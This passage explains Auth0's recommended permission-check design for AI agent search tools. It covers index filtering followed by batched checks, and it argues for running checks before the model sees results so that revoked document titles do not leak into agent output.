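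For searches, Auth0 recommends filtering with the index and then confirming the results with permission checks. If Alice's agent needs 50 documents, a join with the index returns 50 that she could read a few seconds ago, and one batch of 50 checks removes any she can no longer read. Without the index, the tool would need about 2,500 checks to find 50 readable documents.

Auth0 considers it reasonable for search results to show a document's title, date or owner for a few seconds after access is revoked, because a check will stop a user who clicks on it. When an agent searches, the tool may put the text straight into the prompt without a click, and even a title such as "Finance redundancies, March" can end up in the agent's next email. The tool should therefore run its 50 checks before the model receives anything, including the titles.
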